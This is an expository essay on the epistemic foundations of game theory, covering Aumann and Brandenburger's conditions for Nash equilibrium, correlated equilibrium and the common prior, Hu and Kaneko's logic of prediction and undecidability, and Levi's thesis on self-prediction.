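Suppose Ann chooses s and Bob chooses t, both are rational, and each is certain of the other's choice and right about it. Ann's conjecture gives t probability 1, so her expected payoff from each action is its payoff against t. Since she is rational, s is a best response to t. By the same reasoning, t is a best response to s, so (s, t) is a Nash equilibrium.

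The proof does little more than restate the definition, but Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, point out how few assumptions it needs. Each player must know their own payoffs and the other's choice, but need not know the other's payoffs or believe that the other is rational.

They illustrate this with a coordination game. Ann and Bob each choose high or low. Both get 2 if both choose high, 1 if both choose low, and 0 if their choices differ. Each player has three types, and here a type determines the player's choice as well as the player's beliefs. A common prior gives the pairs of types these probabilities:

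| | B1 (high) | B2 (low) | B3 (low) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1 (high)** | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| **A2 (low)** | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| **A3 (low)** | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Players know only their own type, so each gives probability one half to each of two opposing types. Suppose the actual types are A3 and B3. Ann is certain that Bob chooses low, because the two types she considers possible, B2 and B3, both do. Bob is likewise certain that Ann chooses low. Both are right, and low is the best response to low, so they play an equilibrium.

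But Ann gives a probability of one half to Bob being B2. B2 thinks Ann is equally likely to choose high or low, so high would be worth 1 to him and low only 0.5, yet he chooses low. Ann therefore gives a probability of one half to Bob being irrational, and Bob has the same doubt about her because she might be A2. So common belief in rationality is neither sufficient nor necessary for equilibrium play.

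Suppose instead that Ann's beliefs stay the same but Bob is certain she will choose high. He chooses high, she chooses low, and both get 0. Both are still rational, but his mistake has made her belief about him false too. In other games, one player's error can prevent an equilibrium even when the other player is right. In Bonanno's game with four strategies each, suppose player 2 chooses e because he is certain that player 1 will choose B, while player 1 foresees this and chooses A, her best response to e. Player 2 gets 3, but would have got 4 from f.

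Players can also reach an equilibrium without knowing each other's choices. In the coordination game, low is a best response for any player who assigns a probability of at least 2/3 to the other choosing low. If Ann and Bob each assign this a probability of 0.7, they will both choose low.

### Mixed strategies as beliefs

In matching pennies, two rational players can't both know what the other will do, because no pair of pure choices is an equilibrium. The usual prediction is the mixed equilibrium, in which each player shows heads with probability one half. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) finds it hard to accept that serious people would base important decisions on a coin toss whose only purpose in equilibrium is to keep the other players from changing their strategies.

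Harsanyi had suggested a way round this in 1973, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in terms of moods. Each player's payoffs vary slightly with a mood that only that player knows. Given her mood, Ann has a single best action, but Bob can only assign probabilities to her actions because he doesn't know her mood. For almost all mixed equilibria, these probabilities approach those of the equilibrium as the variations shrink.

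In Aumann's account of matching pennies, which leaves out the moods, Ann knows what she will do, Bob gives each side of her coin a probability of one half, and Ann knows that he does. Ann's mixed strategy describes Bob's uncertainty about her choice, as Spohn had also proposed. On a rival interpretation that doesn't involve beliefs, a mixed strategy gives the proportion of a large population that plays each action.

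If mixed strategies are beliefs, a mixed equilibrium is a relation between conjectures. Let p be Bob's conjecture about Ann and q be Ann's conjecture about Bob. Aumann and Brandenburger prove that (p, q) is a Nash equilibrium if Ann and Bob have mutual knowledge of three things:

- the payoffs
- each other's rationality
- the conjectures p and q

Here, knowing something means giving it probability 1. One level of knowledge is enough, so Bob has to know Ann's conjecture, but Ann need not know that he knows it. Tan and Werlang had earlier derived equilibrium by assuming common knowledge.

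The proof starts with any action a to which p gives positive probability. Bob considers it possible that Ann chooses a, and he is certain that she is rational, that her conjecture is q, and that her payoffs are those in the matrix. All four must therefore hold together in some world, so a is a best response to q. By the same argument, every action to which q gives positive probability is a best response to p, so p and q form a mixed equilibrium.

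Mutual knowledge of rationality is necessary here because the players know each other's conjectures but not each other's choices. Suppose that in the coordination game Ann is certain that Bob will choose low, Bob thinks Ann is equally likely to choose high or low, and each knows the other's conjecture. Ann chooses low and Bob chooses high, so both are rational. But the conjectures are not an equilibrium, since Bob gives probability one half to Ann choosing high, which is a bad response to her conjecture that he will choose low. He can hold his conjecture only because he thinks Ann may be irrational.

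The theorem predicts the players' beliefs but may do little to narrow down their choices. The coordination game has a mixed equilibrium in which each player assigns probability 1/3 to the other choosing high. High and low then have the same expected payoff, 2/3, so Ann can rationally choose high while Bob rationally chooses low, and both get nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some authors question the predictive power of Nash equilibrium for this reason.

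It may also seem odd to assume that Ann knows what Bob expects of her. Aumann and Brandenburger give the example of a woman buying a car. The salesman has statistics on how customers bargain, and she knows these statistics, so she knows his conjecture about her. He probably does not know that she knows it, in which case the knowledge is mutual but not common. Aumann and Brandenburger say they do not want to make too much of this example.

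### Three or more players

If Charles joins the game, he and Bob may hold different conjectures about Ann, and it is then unclear which of the two should count as her mixed strategy. Charles may also think that Ann's and Bob's choices are correlated, which no pair of separate mixed strategies can represent. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore need stronger assumptions for three or more players:

- The players have a common prior, so any differences between their beliefs come from differences in information.
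- They have mutual knowledge of the payoffs and of rationality.
- They have common knowledge of their conjectures.

If the common prior gives these conditions positive probability, then all the players other than Ann have the same conjecture about her, and the same is true of every other player. These shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

In all the worlds where the players have common knowledge of a particular set of conjectures, Ann has the same conjecture about Bob and Charles whatever she chooses, so her choice carries no information about theirs. The same is true of Bob's choice and of Charles's. Within these worlds, the three choices are therefore independent under the common prior. Every conjecture comes from this one distribution, so the conjectures agree, and the two-player argument then shows that they form an equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists independence among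 the theorem's assumptions, but this proof derives it from the common prior and common knowledge together.

To predict an equilibrium, it is not enough for the players to know what each thinks about every other player separately. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, Ann goes up or down, Bob left or right, and Charles west or east. All three get 1 at (up, left, west), (up, right, east), (down, right, west) and (down, left, east). At the other four profiles they all get 0, except that Ann gets 1 at (down, left, west). The common prior gives each of the first four profiles a probability of 1/4. Everyone is then sure of the highest possible payoff, so everyone is rational. It is also common knowledge that each player assigns probability 1/2 to each action of every other player.

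Independent half-and-half mixtures are not an equilibrium, because against them Ann expects a payoff of 1/2 from up and 3/4 from down. The players in the example do not know which combinations of choices the others expect. When Ann goes up, she expects either left with west or right with east. When she goes down, she expects either left with east or right with west. Bob and Charles cannot tell which of these two pairs of combinations she expects.

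Another example shows the need for a common prior. Ann and Bob play matching pennies, and Charles bets on the result by choosing west or east. West pays him 3 if the coins match and nothing if they differ, while east always pays him 2. Everyone gives each side of each coin a probability of 1/2, but Charles gives a match a probability of 3/4. He therefore expects 2.25 from west and chooses it. All this can be common knowledge. But in the game's only equilibrium Charles chooses east, because independent fair coins match half the time and west would be worth only 1.5. A common prior would exclude his conjecture, since Ann's expectations about Bob's coin are the same whichever side she shows.

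Even with a common prior, mutual knowledge of the conjectures does not guarantee an equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger construct a version in which Charles has private information that makes a match seem three times as likely as a mismatch. All three players know one another's conjectures, but this knowledge is not common, and again the conjectures do not form an equilibrium. Such examples exist for any finite number of levels of knowledge. *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium* (Brandl, 2026) lists several later papers that reach the original conclusion with weaker assumptions about common knowledge.

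### Correlated equilibrium

Aumann considers mixed equilibria rather unnatural when interpreted as beliefs, because the players must act as if each knew exactly what the others believe about them. He drops this requirement but keeps a common prior and common knowledge of rationality. These two assumptions lead to correlated equilibrium, which he had introduced in 1974.

A correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over strategy profiles. Imagine that a mediator draws a profile from the distribution and tells each player privately which action to take. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey. With P for the distribution, this means that for every action s of Ann's and every alternative t,

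Σ P(s, b) [u_A(s, b) − u_A(t, b)] ≥ 0, summing over Bob's actions b,

and similarly for Bob. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent.

Aumann's example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 6. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither swerves, both get 0. Suppose the mediator chooses with equal probability among the three profiles in which at least one driver swerves. A driver told to swerve thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, and so expects 4 from swerving and 3.5 from going straight. A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve, and gets 7 instead of 6 by obeying. Each driver gets 5 on average, compared with about 4.67 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. No lottery over the game's Nash equilibria would give both drivers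 5.

Rational players can arrive at such a distribution without a mediator. Suppose a model has a common prior and every player is rational at every world, which amounts to common knowledge of rationality. Let P(s, b) be the prior probability that Ann chooses s and Bob chooses b. In each information cell where Ann chooses s, switching to t would not raise her expected payoff. Multiplying each of these inequalities by the prior probability of its cell, then adding them up over all the cells where she chooses s, gives the inequality above. Because the prior is common, the same P also satisfies the inequalities for Bob, so it is a correlated equilibrium. Conversely, every correlated equilibrium comes from such a model, with the mediator's possible draws as the worlds.

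In the running example, a correlated equilibrium gives z and r zero probability. The inequalities then require (x, l) and (y, c) each to be at least as likely as (x, c) and as (y, l). The probability that the players fail to coordinate is therefore at most one half. Without a common prior, they could be rational, have common belief in rationality, and still be certain not to coordinate.

Aumann defends the common prior by comparing probabilities with tastes. It makes no sense to ask an expert what one's tastes should be, but it does make sense to ask an expert how likely something is. People who have always had the same information, he argues, have no rational basis for different probabilities. He also shows how weak the predictions become without the assumption, using a zero-sum game in which Bob pays Ann these amounts:

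| | left | centre | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **middle** | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| **bottom** | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The only equilibrium is (top, left), where Ann wins 1. But suppose Ann always chooses middle or bottom and Bob always chooses centre or right. Whatever they choose, each gives a probability of 2/3 to the opponent's choice that would win them 9. Each then expects to win 3, more than the 2 that Ann would get from top or Bob from left. Both are rational, and this can be common knowledge, even though one player's gain is the other's loss.

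Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial and stresses that Aumann's result depends on it. Aumann's defence is strongest for people who began with the same information and then learned different things. Two strangers did not begin with the same information, so their common prior would describe a starting point that neither ever had.

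### The payoff a rational player can expect

Aumann and Drèze (2008) use the same two assumptions in *Rational expectations in games* to ask what payoff a player can reasonably expect. The answer depends on the player's beliefs as well as the payoff matrix, so they study "game situations", each consisting of a game and the players' beliefs. They call Ann's expected payoff in a game situation a rational expectation if the players have common knowledge of rationality and a common prior.

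If the players in a two-person zero-sum game are rational and share a common prior, Ann must expect the game's value v, which is the most she can guarantee herself on average by mixing her actions. Whatever her conjecture, at least one of her actions has an expected payoff of v or more, so because she is rational, she expects at least v. Bob likewise expects at least −v. Under the common prior, their average expectations add up to zero, so neither can ever expect more than this minimum. In Aumann's three-by-three game, Ann must therefore expect 1 and Bob −1, so the common prior rules out the beliefs with which both expected to win 3.

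For other games, Aumann and Drèze use a doubled game, which contains two copies of each of Ann's strategies. A payoff is a rational expectation for Ann if and only if it is her expected payoff after some recommendation in some correlated equilibrium of the doubled game. The doubled game has two copies because two types of Ann may choose the same strategy but hold different conjectures. In the original game, one recommendation would cover both types, so the expected payoff after it would be an average of theirs. With two copies, the mediator can recommend one to the type of interest and the other to all other types that choose the same strategy.

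In the running example, Ann's rational expectations are all the payoffs from 2 to 3. She is certain that Bob will choose l or c, so she can get at least 2 by responding to whichever is more likely, and she can never get more than 3. Arieli (2008), in *Towards a Characterization of Rational Expectations*, describes a class of games for which one can find the rational expectations from the payoff matrix, without using belief systems.

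### Where correct beliefs could come from

The theorems show that certain beliefs lead to equilibrium, but not how players come to have those beliefs. Ann has reason to play her part in an equilibrium only if she believes Bob will play his, and he has reason to play his only if he believes she will play hers. Aumann wrote in 1987 that to many people this will sound like "a plain old circular argument". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that knowing the other's choice seems to contradict the idea of a simultaneous game. Aumann and Brandenburger leave the circularity unresolved and describe their framework as a language for stating what players do and believe, not why.

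One reply is that conventions supply the beliefs. Drivers know which side of the road others will use without working it out from anyone's payoffs. Aumann and Brandenburger use a theorem of Brandenburger and Dekel to show that a convention already in place is a Nash equilibrium if and only if it is common knowledge that everyone is acting rationally. This reply works best for coordination games, because there a convention tells players what others will do when reasoning about rationality can't. It doesn't help two people who share no convention for their situation.

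Players can also rely on history, as the car buyer and the salesman do. If people in Ann's town have nearly always chosen l in Bob's position, she has good evidence that he will choose l, even if she has never met him. Because her evidence is about people like Bob, it usually makes her fairly confident but not certain. That is enough in the coordination game, where a probability of 2/3 already makes low a best response, but it might not be enough in a game with a narrower margin.

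Whether players reach an equilibrium through repeated play depends on how they learn. Suppose Ann starts with high and Bob with low in the coordination game. If each chooses the best response to the other's last choice, they swap actions every round and never coordinate. If each instead chooses the best response to the average of all the other's past choices, they swap only once. Each has then seen one high and one low, so high is worth 1 and low 0.5, and both choose high from the third round on.

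All these replies require the observer to know more about the players than the payoff matrix and their rationality, such as their customs or their past games. If two strangers play an unfamiliar game, the observer may be able to predict only that they will choose strategies that survive iterated elimination of dominated strategies. Some theorists still try to predict an equilibrium from reasoning alone. Hu and Kaneko, for example, derive Nash play from a single player's deliberation.

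### Zero-sum games without mutual knowledge

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, avoid assumptions about what players know of each other's rationality or conjectures. They consider rules that specify which actions are plausible for each player, both in a given two-player game and in every smaller game that results from removing some of the actions. They impose two conditions on such a rule:

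- *Rationality*: in each game, a single conjecture makes all of a player's plausible actions best responses. Equivalently, the player's plausible actions are those used in some strategy, pure or mixed, that nothing strictly dominates.
- *Inheritance*: if one removes some or all of the implausible actions from a game, the actions that were plausible remain plausible.

Together these conditions imply an equilibrium. Let S be Ann's plausible actions and T be Bob's. If we remove Bob's implausible actions but keep all of Ann's, the actions in S are still plausible by inheritance, so by rationality they are all best responses to a single conjecture q over T. If we instead remove only Ann's implausible actions, the actions in T are likewise all best responses to a single conjecture p over S. Every action with positive probability under p is therefore a best response to q, and every action with positive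 probability under q is a best response to p, so (p, q) is a Nash equilibrium.

Almost all zero-sum games have exactly one equilibrium, as do all the smaller games within them. The exceptions depend on coincidences among the payoffs, such as ties. Brandl and Brandt prove that, outside these exceptions, only one rule satisfies both conditions. It counts an action as plausible if and only if the action has positive probability in the equilibrium strategy.

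In Aumann's three-by-three game, common belief in rationality allows Ann to choose middle, which is rational if she expects Bob to choose centre. The two conditions together exclude it. Suppose a rule made middle Ann's only plausible action and centre Bob's. If top and bottom were removed, Bob would lose 9 with centre and win 9 with right, so centre would no longer be plausible, which violates inheritance. Any rule that satisfies both conditions leaves only top for Ann and left for Bob.

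The stricter form of rationality is essential. Rationalizability allows each action to have its own supporting conjecture, whereas Brandl and Brandt require one conjecture to support all of a player's plausible actions. If they relax this requirement but keep inheritance, the most permissive rule is exactly rationalizability. Inheritance can therefore replace common knowledge of rationality in the argument for iterated elimination. It is still an assumption about both players, since Brandl and Brandt interpret it as a mutual understanding that judgements of plausibility still hold after implausible actions are removed. Someone who thinks that Ann may have guessed centre has no reason to accept this assumption.

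The result identifies which actions the players may use but not their probabilities. In matching pennies, both sides of the coin are plausible, and a player who thinks the opponent favours heads can exploit this. Outside zero-sum games, the conditions may also fail to select one equilibrium. In the coordination game, a rule that satisfies them can count only high as plausible for both players, only low, or both actions. For some games, including a four-by-three game with only one equilibrium, no rule satisfies both conditions. The argument also covers only two players, because with three, the conjectures that support the plausible actions may differ about the same player or correlate the opponents' choices.

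## Predicting from inside the game

The equilibrium theorems describe Ann and Bob from the outside. An observer can compare Ann's conjecture with Bob's choice to see whether she was right, but Ann has to act before she can do that. She also still has to make her own choice, which an observer can treat as one more event.

Hu's *Prediction/Decision Making in Epistemic Logic* (2014) lists three ways for a player to proceed. Ann can choose without predicting what Bob will do, for instance by picking a strategy that is best whatever he does. She can treat Bob as part of nature and extrapolate from past behaviour. Or she can infer his choice from his preferences and how he makes decisions. The economists Tai-Wei Hu and Mamoru Kaneko have worked out the third way in detail.

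### Simulating the other player

To infer what Bob will choose, Ann imagines deciding in his place. But Bob decides by predicting her, so she has to imagine him imagining her decision, and so on without end. This whole regress takes place in Ann's mind, and Bob has his own, which may differ.

*Epistemological Bases for Nash and Rationalizability Theories of Prediction/Decision-Making in Games* (Hu and Kaneko, 2026) compares two criteria that players might apply at every step. Let E_A be the set of Ann's possible decisions and E_B the set of Bob's. E_B is also the set of Ann's predictions.

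- *Nash criterion*: every strategy in E_A is a best response to all the strategies in E_B, and every strategy in E_B is a best response to all those in E_A.
- *Rationalizability criterion*: every strategy in E_A is a best response to some strategy in E_B, and every strategy in E_B is a best response to some strategy in E_A.

Each criterion works like a pair of simultaneous equations with two unknown sets. Several pairs of sets may satisfy it. Hu and Kaneko look for the largest pair, because Ann has no reason to ignore a choice that the criterion allows Bob.

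Every finite game has a largest pair of strategy sets that satisfies the rationalizability criterion. These sets contain the strategies left after the players repeatedly discard those that are not a best response to any single remaining strategy of the other player. This test is somewhat stricter than iterated elimination of dominated strategies because it considers only conjectures in which a player is certain of the other's action.

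A pair of sets satisfies the Nash criterion if and only if every profile formed from them is a Nash equilibrium. Whether there is a largest such pair depends on interchangeability, a property that John Nash introduced in 1951. The equilibria of a game are interchangeable if, whenever (s, t) and (s′, t′) are equilibria, so are (s, t′) and (s′, t). Ann can then play her part of any equilibrium without knowing which one Bob has in mind. A game is solvable if it has at least one equilibrium and its equilibria are interchangeable. In a solvable game, the largest pair exists and consists of each player's equilibrium strategies.

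The running example is not solvable in pure strategies, since (x, l) and (y, c) are equilibria but (x, c) is not. The sets {x} and {l} satisfy the Nash criterion, and so do {y} and {c}, but their unions, {x, y} and {l, c}, do not. Nash used the term "subsolution" for a maximal set of interchangeable equilibria, and this game has two.

### One equilibrium, six rationalizable strategies

The two criteria can give very different predictions even when a game has only one pure equilibrium. Hu and Kaneko illustrate this with the following game:

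| | left | centre | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **top** | 5, 5 | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |
| **middle** | −2, −2 | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **bottom** | −2, −2 | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (top, left), so the Nash criterion allows only top for Ann and left for Bob. The other four strategies form a game of matching pennies, in which one player always wants to switch.

Yet all six strategies are rationalizable. Top and left are best responses to each other. The other four strategies form a cycle in which middle is a best response to centre, centre to bottom, bottom to right, and right to middle. So Ann can choose middle because she expects Bob to choose centre, and she can expect that because she thinks he expects her to choose bottom, and so on round the cycle. She need not be certain that Bob will choose centre, since middle can still be best for her if she gives left a probability of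 up to 0.3 and centre the rest.

This example depends on excluding mixed strategies. If the players can mix, an even mixture of middle and bottom against an even mixture of centre and right is also an equilibrium. Middle is not a best response to left, so the equilibria are no longer interchangeable and the game is unsolvable. *Critical Comparisons between the Nash Noncooperative Theory and Rationalizability* (Hu and Kaneko, 2012) lists seven equilibria with mixing. Four of them fail because one player would gain by switching to a strategy outside the mixture, but two equilibria are enough to make the game unsolvable. The paper also repairs the example by replacing every −2 with 1/2. Top then gives Ann 1/2 against the even mixture of centre and right, while middle and bottom give her 0, so the mixed equilibrium disappears, and all six strategies remain rationalizable.

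### Johansen's postulates

The economist Leif Johansen tried in 1982 to derive equilibrium from what rational players can work out for themselves. As Hu and Kaneko restate them, four of his postulates are:

1. A player decides only on the basis of both players' available strategies and payoffs.
2. A player assumes that the other is rational in the same way.
3. If any decision is rational for a player, the other can predict it correctly.
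4. A player's decision maximises that player's payoff given the predicted decision of the other.

A fifth concerns how players judge their decisions after they learn the other player's choice, and Hu and Kaneko think it follows from the first four.

Suppose s is a rational decision for Ann and t is one for Bob. By the third postulate, each can predict the other's decision, and by the fourth, each decision is a best response to the other. So (s, t) is an equilibrium, and if the game has only one equilibrium, the postulates single it out. But the argument does not prove that any decision is rational, which is the same gap Spohn found in the argument for self-fulfilling forecasts.

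The third postulate is the most contentious. Hu and Kaneko derive correct prediction from symmetry. Ann can predict Bob because she applies the same criterion as he does and reasons equally well. They report that Bernheim, who criticised the postulates in *Axiomatic Characterizations of Rational Choice in Strategic Environments* (1986), took correct prediction to mean only that a player's belief matches what the other does, wherever that belief came from.

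On Hu and Kaneko's reading, the first three postulates fit both criteria, and only the fourth distinguishes them, if it requires a decision to be best against all the predicted choices. The second postulate is needed to rule out pairs of players who use different criteria. In another of their three-by-three games, Ann has one possible choice if both players use the Nash criterion and three if both use the rationalizability criterion. She has two if she uses the Nash criterion and Bob uses the rationalizability criterion. Her prediction therefore depends on how she believes Bob decides, which the payoff matrix does not specify.

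### When neither yes nor no follows

In an unsolvable game, Ann may be unable to finish her reasoning. Hu and Kaneko prove this in a logic with an operator for the regress. Ir_A(φ, ψ) means that Ann believes φ, believes that Bob believes ψ, believes that Bob believes that she believes φ, and so on. An axiom lets us derive each of these beliefs from Ir_A(φ, ψ), and an induction rule lets us derive Ir_A(φ, ψ) itself, much as in the earlier treatment of common belief.

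Common knowledge describes a group as an observer sees it, while this regress describes one player's thinking and may be false. The two become equivalent if the logic also requires beliefs to be true. Hu and Kaneko (2013), in *Interactive incompleteness for prediction/decision making in games*, illustrate the difference with a Japanese comic story. A jelly maker pretends to be a monk, and a travelling monk challenges him to a debate, which they conduct in gestures. The monk leaves in defeat, convinced he has met a profound Buddhist thinker, while the jelly maker believes they were arguing about his jelly. Both saw the same gestures and agree about who won, but neither has understood the other.

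To state the Nash criterion, the logic has a formula I_A(s), which means that s is a good decision for Ann. Its main axioms are:

- If s is good for Ann, it is a best response to every strategy that she predicts to be good for Bob.
- If s is good for Ann, Bob can predict that it is.
- If s is good for Ann, she predicts that at least one strategy is good for Bob.

An auxiliary axiom makes "good" as inclusive as the others allow. Ann reasons from a regress of beliefs about these axioms and both players' preferences. In a solvable game, she can prove whether each of her strategies is good. In an unsolvable game with an equilibrium, she can still prove that strategies belonging to no equilibrium are not good. However, she cannot prove whether at least one of her equilibrium strategies is good.

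The standard example is the Battle of the Sexes, in which two people want to spend the day together but prefer different activities:

| | board game | hike |
|---|---|---|
| **board game** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **hike** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Ann can't prove that either the board game or the hike is a good decision, nor can she prove that either isn't. As Kaneko writes in *Undecidability*, the criterion gives neither a positive nor a negative recommendation for either strategy. Both coordinated outcomes are consistent with her beliefs, and her premises favour neither. She has not proved that both activities are good, or that she should be indifferent between them. In the running example, she can rule out z but can't reach a conclusion about x or y.

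"Undecidable" here has the same sense as in Gödel's incompleteness theorem, where certain axioms neither prove nor refute some sentence. It does not mean that the game is too hard to compute, since the two equilibria are easy to find in the matrix.

Prediction can fail even without the regress. Suppose Ann gets 1 if she matches Bob and 0 otherwise, while Bob gets the same payoff whatever happens. Bob need not think about Ann, so her reasoning about him stops after one step. But he may choose either action, and she cannot tell which. Hu and Kaneko conclude that prediction fails because Ann cannot read Bob's mind.

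They contrast this with an earlier undecidability result from Kaneko and Nagashima's *Game Logic and its Applications I*, about a three-player game with a single equilibrium in mixed strategies. The players have common knowledge that an equilibrium exists, but they cannot identify it, because their language has no expression for a square root. A richer language would help in that game but not in the Battle of the Sexes.

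Ann needs more information, such as a custom or a memory of what the two did last time. Hu and Kaneko represent it as an equilibrium that both players take as a landmark when they make predictions. In the Battle of the Sexes, one landmark settles the matter. It may not be enough in a game like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **2** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **3** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

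Suppose the landmark is (1, 1). If Ann keeps to row 1, Bob can choose column 1 or 2. If Bob keeps to column 1, Ann can choose row 1 or 3. But if Ann chooses row 3 and Bob chooses column 2, both get nothing. The landmark belongs to two subsolutions and does not indicate which one the players should follow.

Later work treats the regress in other ways. *Small Infinitary Epistemic Logics* (Hu, Kaneko and Suzuki, 2019) allows certain infinitely long formulas, which can state a regress directly. *Epistemic Infinite-Regress Logics* (Hu and Kaneko, 2022) limits how deeply a proof may nest beliefs and lets players start from different basic beliefs.

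### Does rationalizability respect the other player?

Hu and Kaneko argue that Ann should treat Bob as an independent decision-maker, just as an observer treats both of them. In their view, the Nash criterion does this because it makes her consider everything Bob might choose. Under the rationalizability criterion, she may pick any prediction that supports her choice, without a reason to prefer it, and she assumes that Bob does the same.

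In their 2012 paper, Hu and Kaneko present this as a dilemma. If a supporting prediction only has to exist, Ann is like Aesop's fox, who finds a convenient reason for not wanting the grapes. If something determines which prediction she uses, it lies outside the strategies and payoffs, contrary to Johansen's first postulate. They think this second reading leads to complete determinism, which leaves a player nothing to decide.

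In Bernheim's theory, the word "some" need not describe a step in Ann's reasoning, although the dilemma assumes that it does. Ann has a conjecture about Bob, consistent with what she knows, and she maximises expected utility against it. An observer who does not know her conjecture can say only that some conjecture must support her choice. Suppose that in the running example she gives l a probability of 0.6 and c a probability of 0.4. Then x has an expected utility of 2.2 and y has 1.8, so she chooses x. She has considered both of Bob's possible choices, and she did not adopt her conjecture to justify x. This is hard to see in Hu and Kaneko's version because each of its predictions is a single strategy.

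Respecting Bob's independence doesn't require the Nash criterion either. Hu and Kaneko mention two other rules that take account of all the predicted choices. Ann could choose the action with the best worst case, or give each of Bob's possible choices the same probability. In the Battle of the Sexes, the second rule would at least produce a decision, but Ann and Bob would spend the day apart. The board game would be worth 1.5 to Ann and the hike 1, while Bob's values would be the reverse. If each foresaw this and responded, they would swap activities and still not meet.

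The Nash criterion also requires a strong assumption about Bob. In the three-by-three game with payoffs of 5 and −2, Ann can ignore centre and right only because she assumes Bob insists on a strategy that is best against everything he predicts. If he instead acted on a conjecture, he might choose centre or right.

Bernheim begins his positive case by assuming that players regard one another's choices as uncertain events, and that it is common knowledge that they all satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty. To expect an equilibrium, one must also assume something about the players' psychology. He borrows Schelling's example of two people who must meet in New York without having agreed on a place. Natives go to Grand Central Station and tourists go to the Empire State Building. If a native has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, neither place stands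 out. Bernheim then asks what would happen if a reader played a game against him. The reader might depart from the equilibrium strategy, expecting him to make an unconventional choice, or Bernheim might follow convention, expecting the reader to play the equilibrium. He calls this a question of "psychology, not rationality".

Each side has an example that makes its own prediction look natural. In Hu and Kaneko's game, the equilibrium gives each player 5, while players who try to outguess each other with the remaining strategies average 0. In Bernheim's game, the only equilibrium gives each player 3, while a guessing contest among other rationalizable strategies gives each an average of 3.5 if both guess equally well. Perhaps (top, left) seems so obvious in the first game because of the payoffs rather than because it is the only pure equilibrium.

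The objection is stronger when rationalizability is used as advice. The cycle from middle to centre, bottom and right gives Ann no reason to enter it at any particular point, or at all. She needs a conjecture to choose, and the theory does not supply one. But this does not make rationalizability a bad theory for an observer. Brandenburger and Dekel describe it as the consequence of common knowledge of the game and of rationality "(and nothing more)". An observer who knows nothing more has no grounds for excluding middle.

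### Predicting one's own choice

The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that Ann can predict her own decision, although it seems that she could if she can simulate Bob's. His thesis is that deliberation crowds out prediction, meaning that while Ann is deciding between x and y, she cannot also assign a probability to choosing x.

One of Levi's arguments concerns what counts as an option. Suppose Ann is certain that she will choose rationally, and she knows her own payoffs and conjecture. If these make x best, she is certain that she will not choose another choice, y. Then y is not something she might do, so it is not an option for her to evaluate. Everything she regards as an option is a rational choice, so principles of rationality cannot help her decide. Levi concluded that a deliberating agent must not take her own rationality for granted.

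Levi and Spohn also argued from betting. A common way to measure a person's probability for an event is to find the highest price she would pay for a bet on it, but this works badly if she controls the event. Under Ann's first conjecture in the running example, x is worth 2.1 and y is worth 1.6. Suppose someone offers her a bet that pays 1 if she chooses y. If she accepts it and chooses y, she loses 0.5 in the game and wins 1, so she would pay up to 0.5 for the bet. If the prize were 10, she would pay up to 9.5. Her price per unit of prize is 0.5 in one case and 0.95 in the other, although she would choose x without a bet. These prices reflect how much she would lose by switching to y, not how likely she thinks she is to choose it.

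Włodek Rabinowicz concluded in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) that neither the betting argument nor the complaint that such probabilities would be useless establishes the thesis. Alan Hájek goes further in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) and defends assigning probabilities to one's options while deliberating about them. The betting example is compatible with this view. It shows that a bet can change what Ann will do, which makes bets a poor measure of her belief, but a belief can exist without a good way to measure it. Someone who has ordered coffee at the same café every morning for years can think it 95 per cent likely that she will order it today and still read the menu before deciding.

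The first argument is harder to dismiss, but it applies mainly when Ann is certain what she will do. If she gives y a small positive probability, she still regards it as something she might do. The two sides may also disagree less than it seems. Yang Liu and Huw Price defend a core of Levi's thesis in *Heart of DARCness* (2019), but they trace some of the dispute to differences in terminology.

Brian Skyrms makes self-prediction part of the decision. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), a player starts with probabilities for her own actions, which represent her current inclinations. She raises the probabilities of actions that look better than her present state of indecision, recalculates, and repeats this until the probabilities stop changing. If the players know one another's starting points and rules of revision, each can follow the other's deliberation, and if both stop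 revising, their probabilities form a Nash equilibrium.

Levi's thesis affects some epistemic models more than others. Aumann's derivation of correlated equilibrium uses a common prior over complete descriptions of the world, which include what Ann does. As Liu points out in *Two Tales of Epistemic Models* (2019), such a prior gives players probabilities for their own actions. One can avoid this problem by treating the prior as an observer's, or as Ann's opinion before she began to deliberate. The problem doesn't arise in the type spaces that Dekel and Siniscalchi prefer, because they contain no beliefs about one's own choice. In such a model, Ann may know that Bob gives x a probability of 0.6, but she does not have to share his opinion.

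### What a modelled player can know about the model

If Ann could write down the epistemic model of her own situation, as the theorist can, her view from inside the game would coincide with the theorist's view from outside. Liu argues that many kinds of player cannot do this.

Suppose there are two worlds. Bob chooses l in the first and c in the second. In the first world Ann considers both worlds possible, and in the second she considers only the second possible. Whatever she knows is true, and she knows that she knows it. But she lacks negative introspection. In the first world she does not know that Bob chooses c, and she does not know that she lacks this knowledge, because she considers the second world possible and in that world she has it.

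If someone tells Ann how her own information works, she can reason in the first world: "If Bob had chosen c, I would be certain of it. I am not certain, so he has chosen l." She has learned what Bob did without receiving any evidence about him. The description of her information was accurate, but her hearing it made it false. Liu concludes that a player without negative introspection cannot know that she lacks it.

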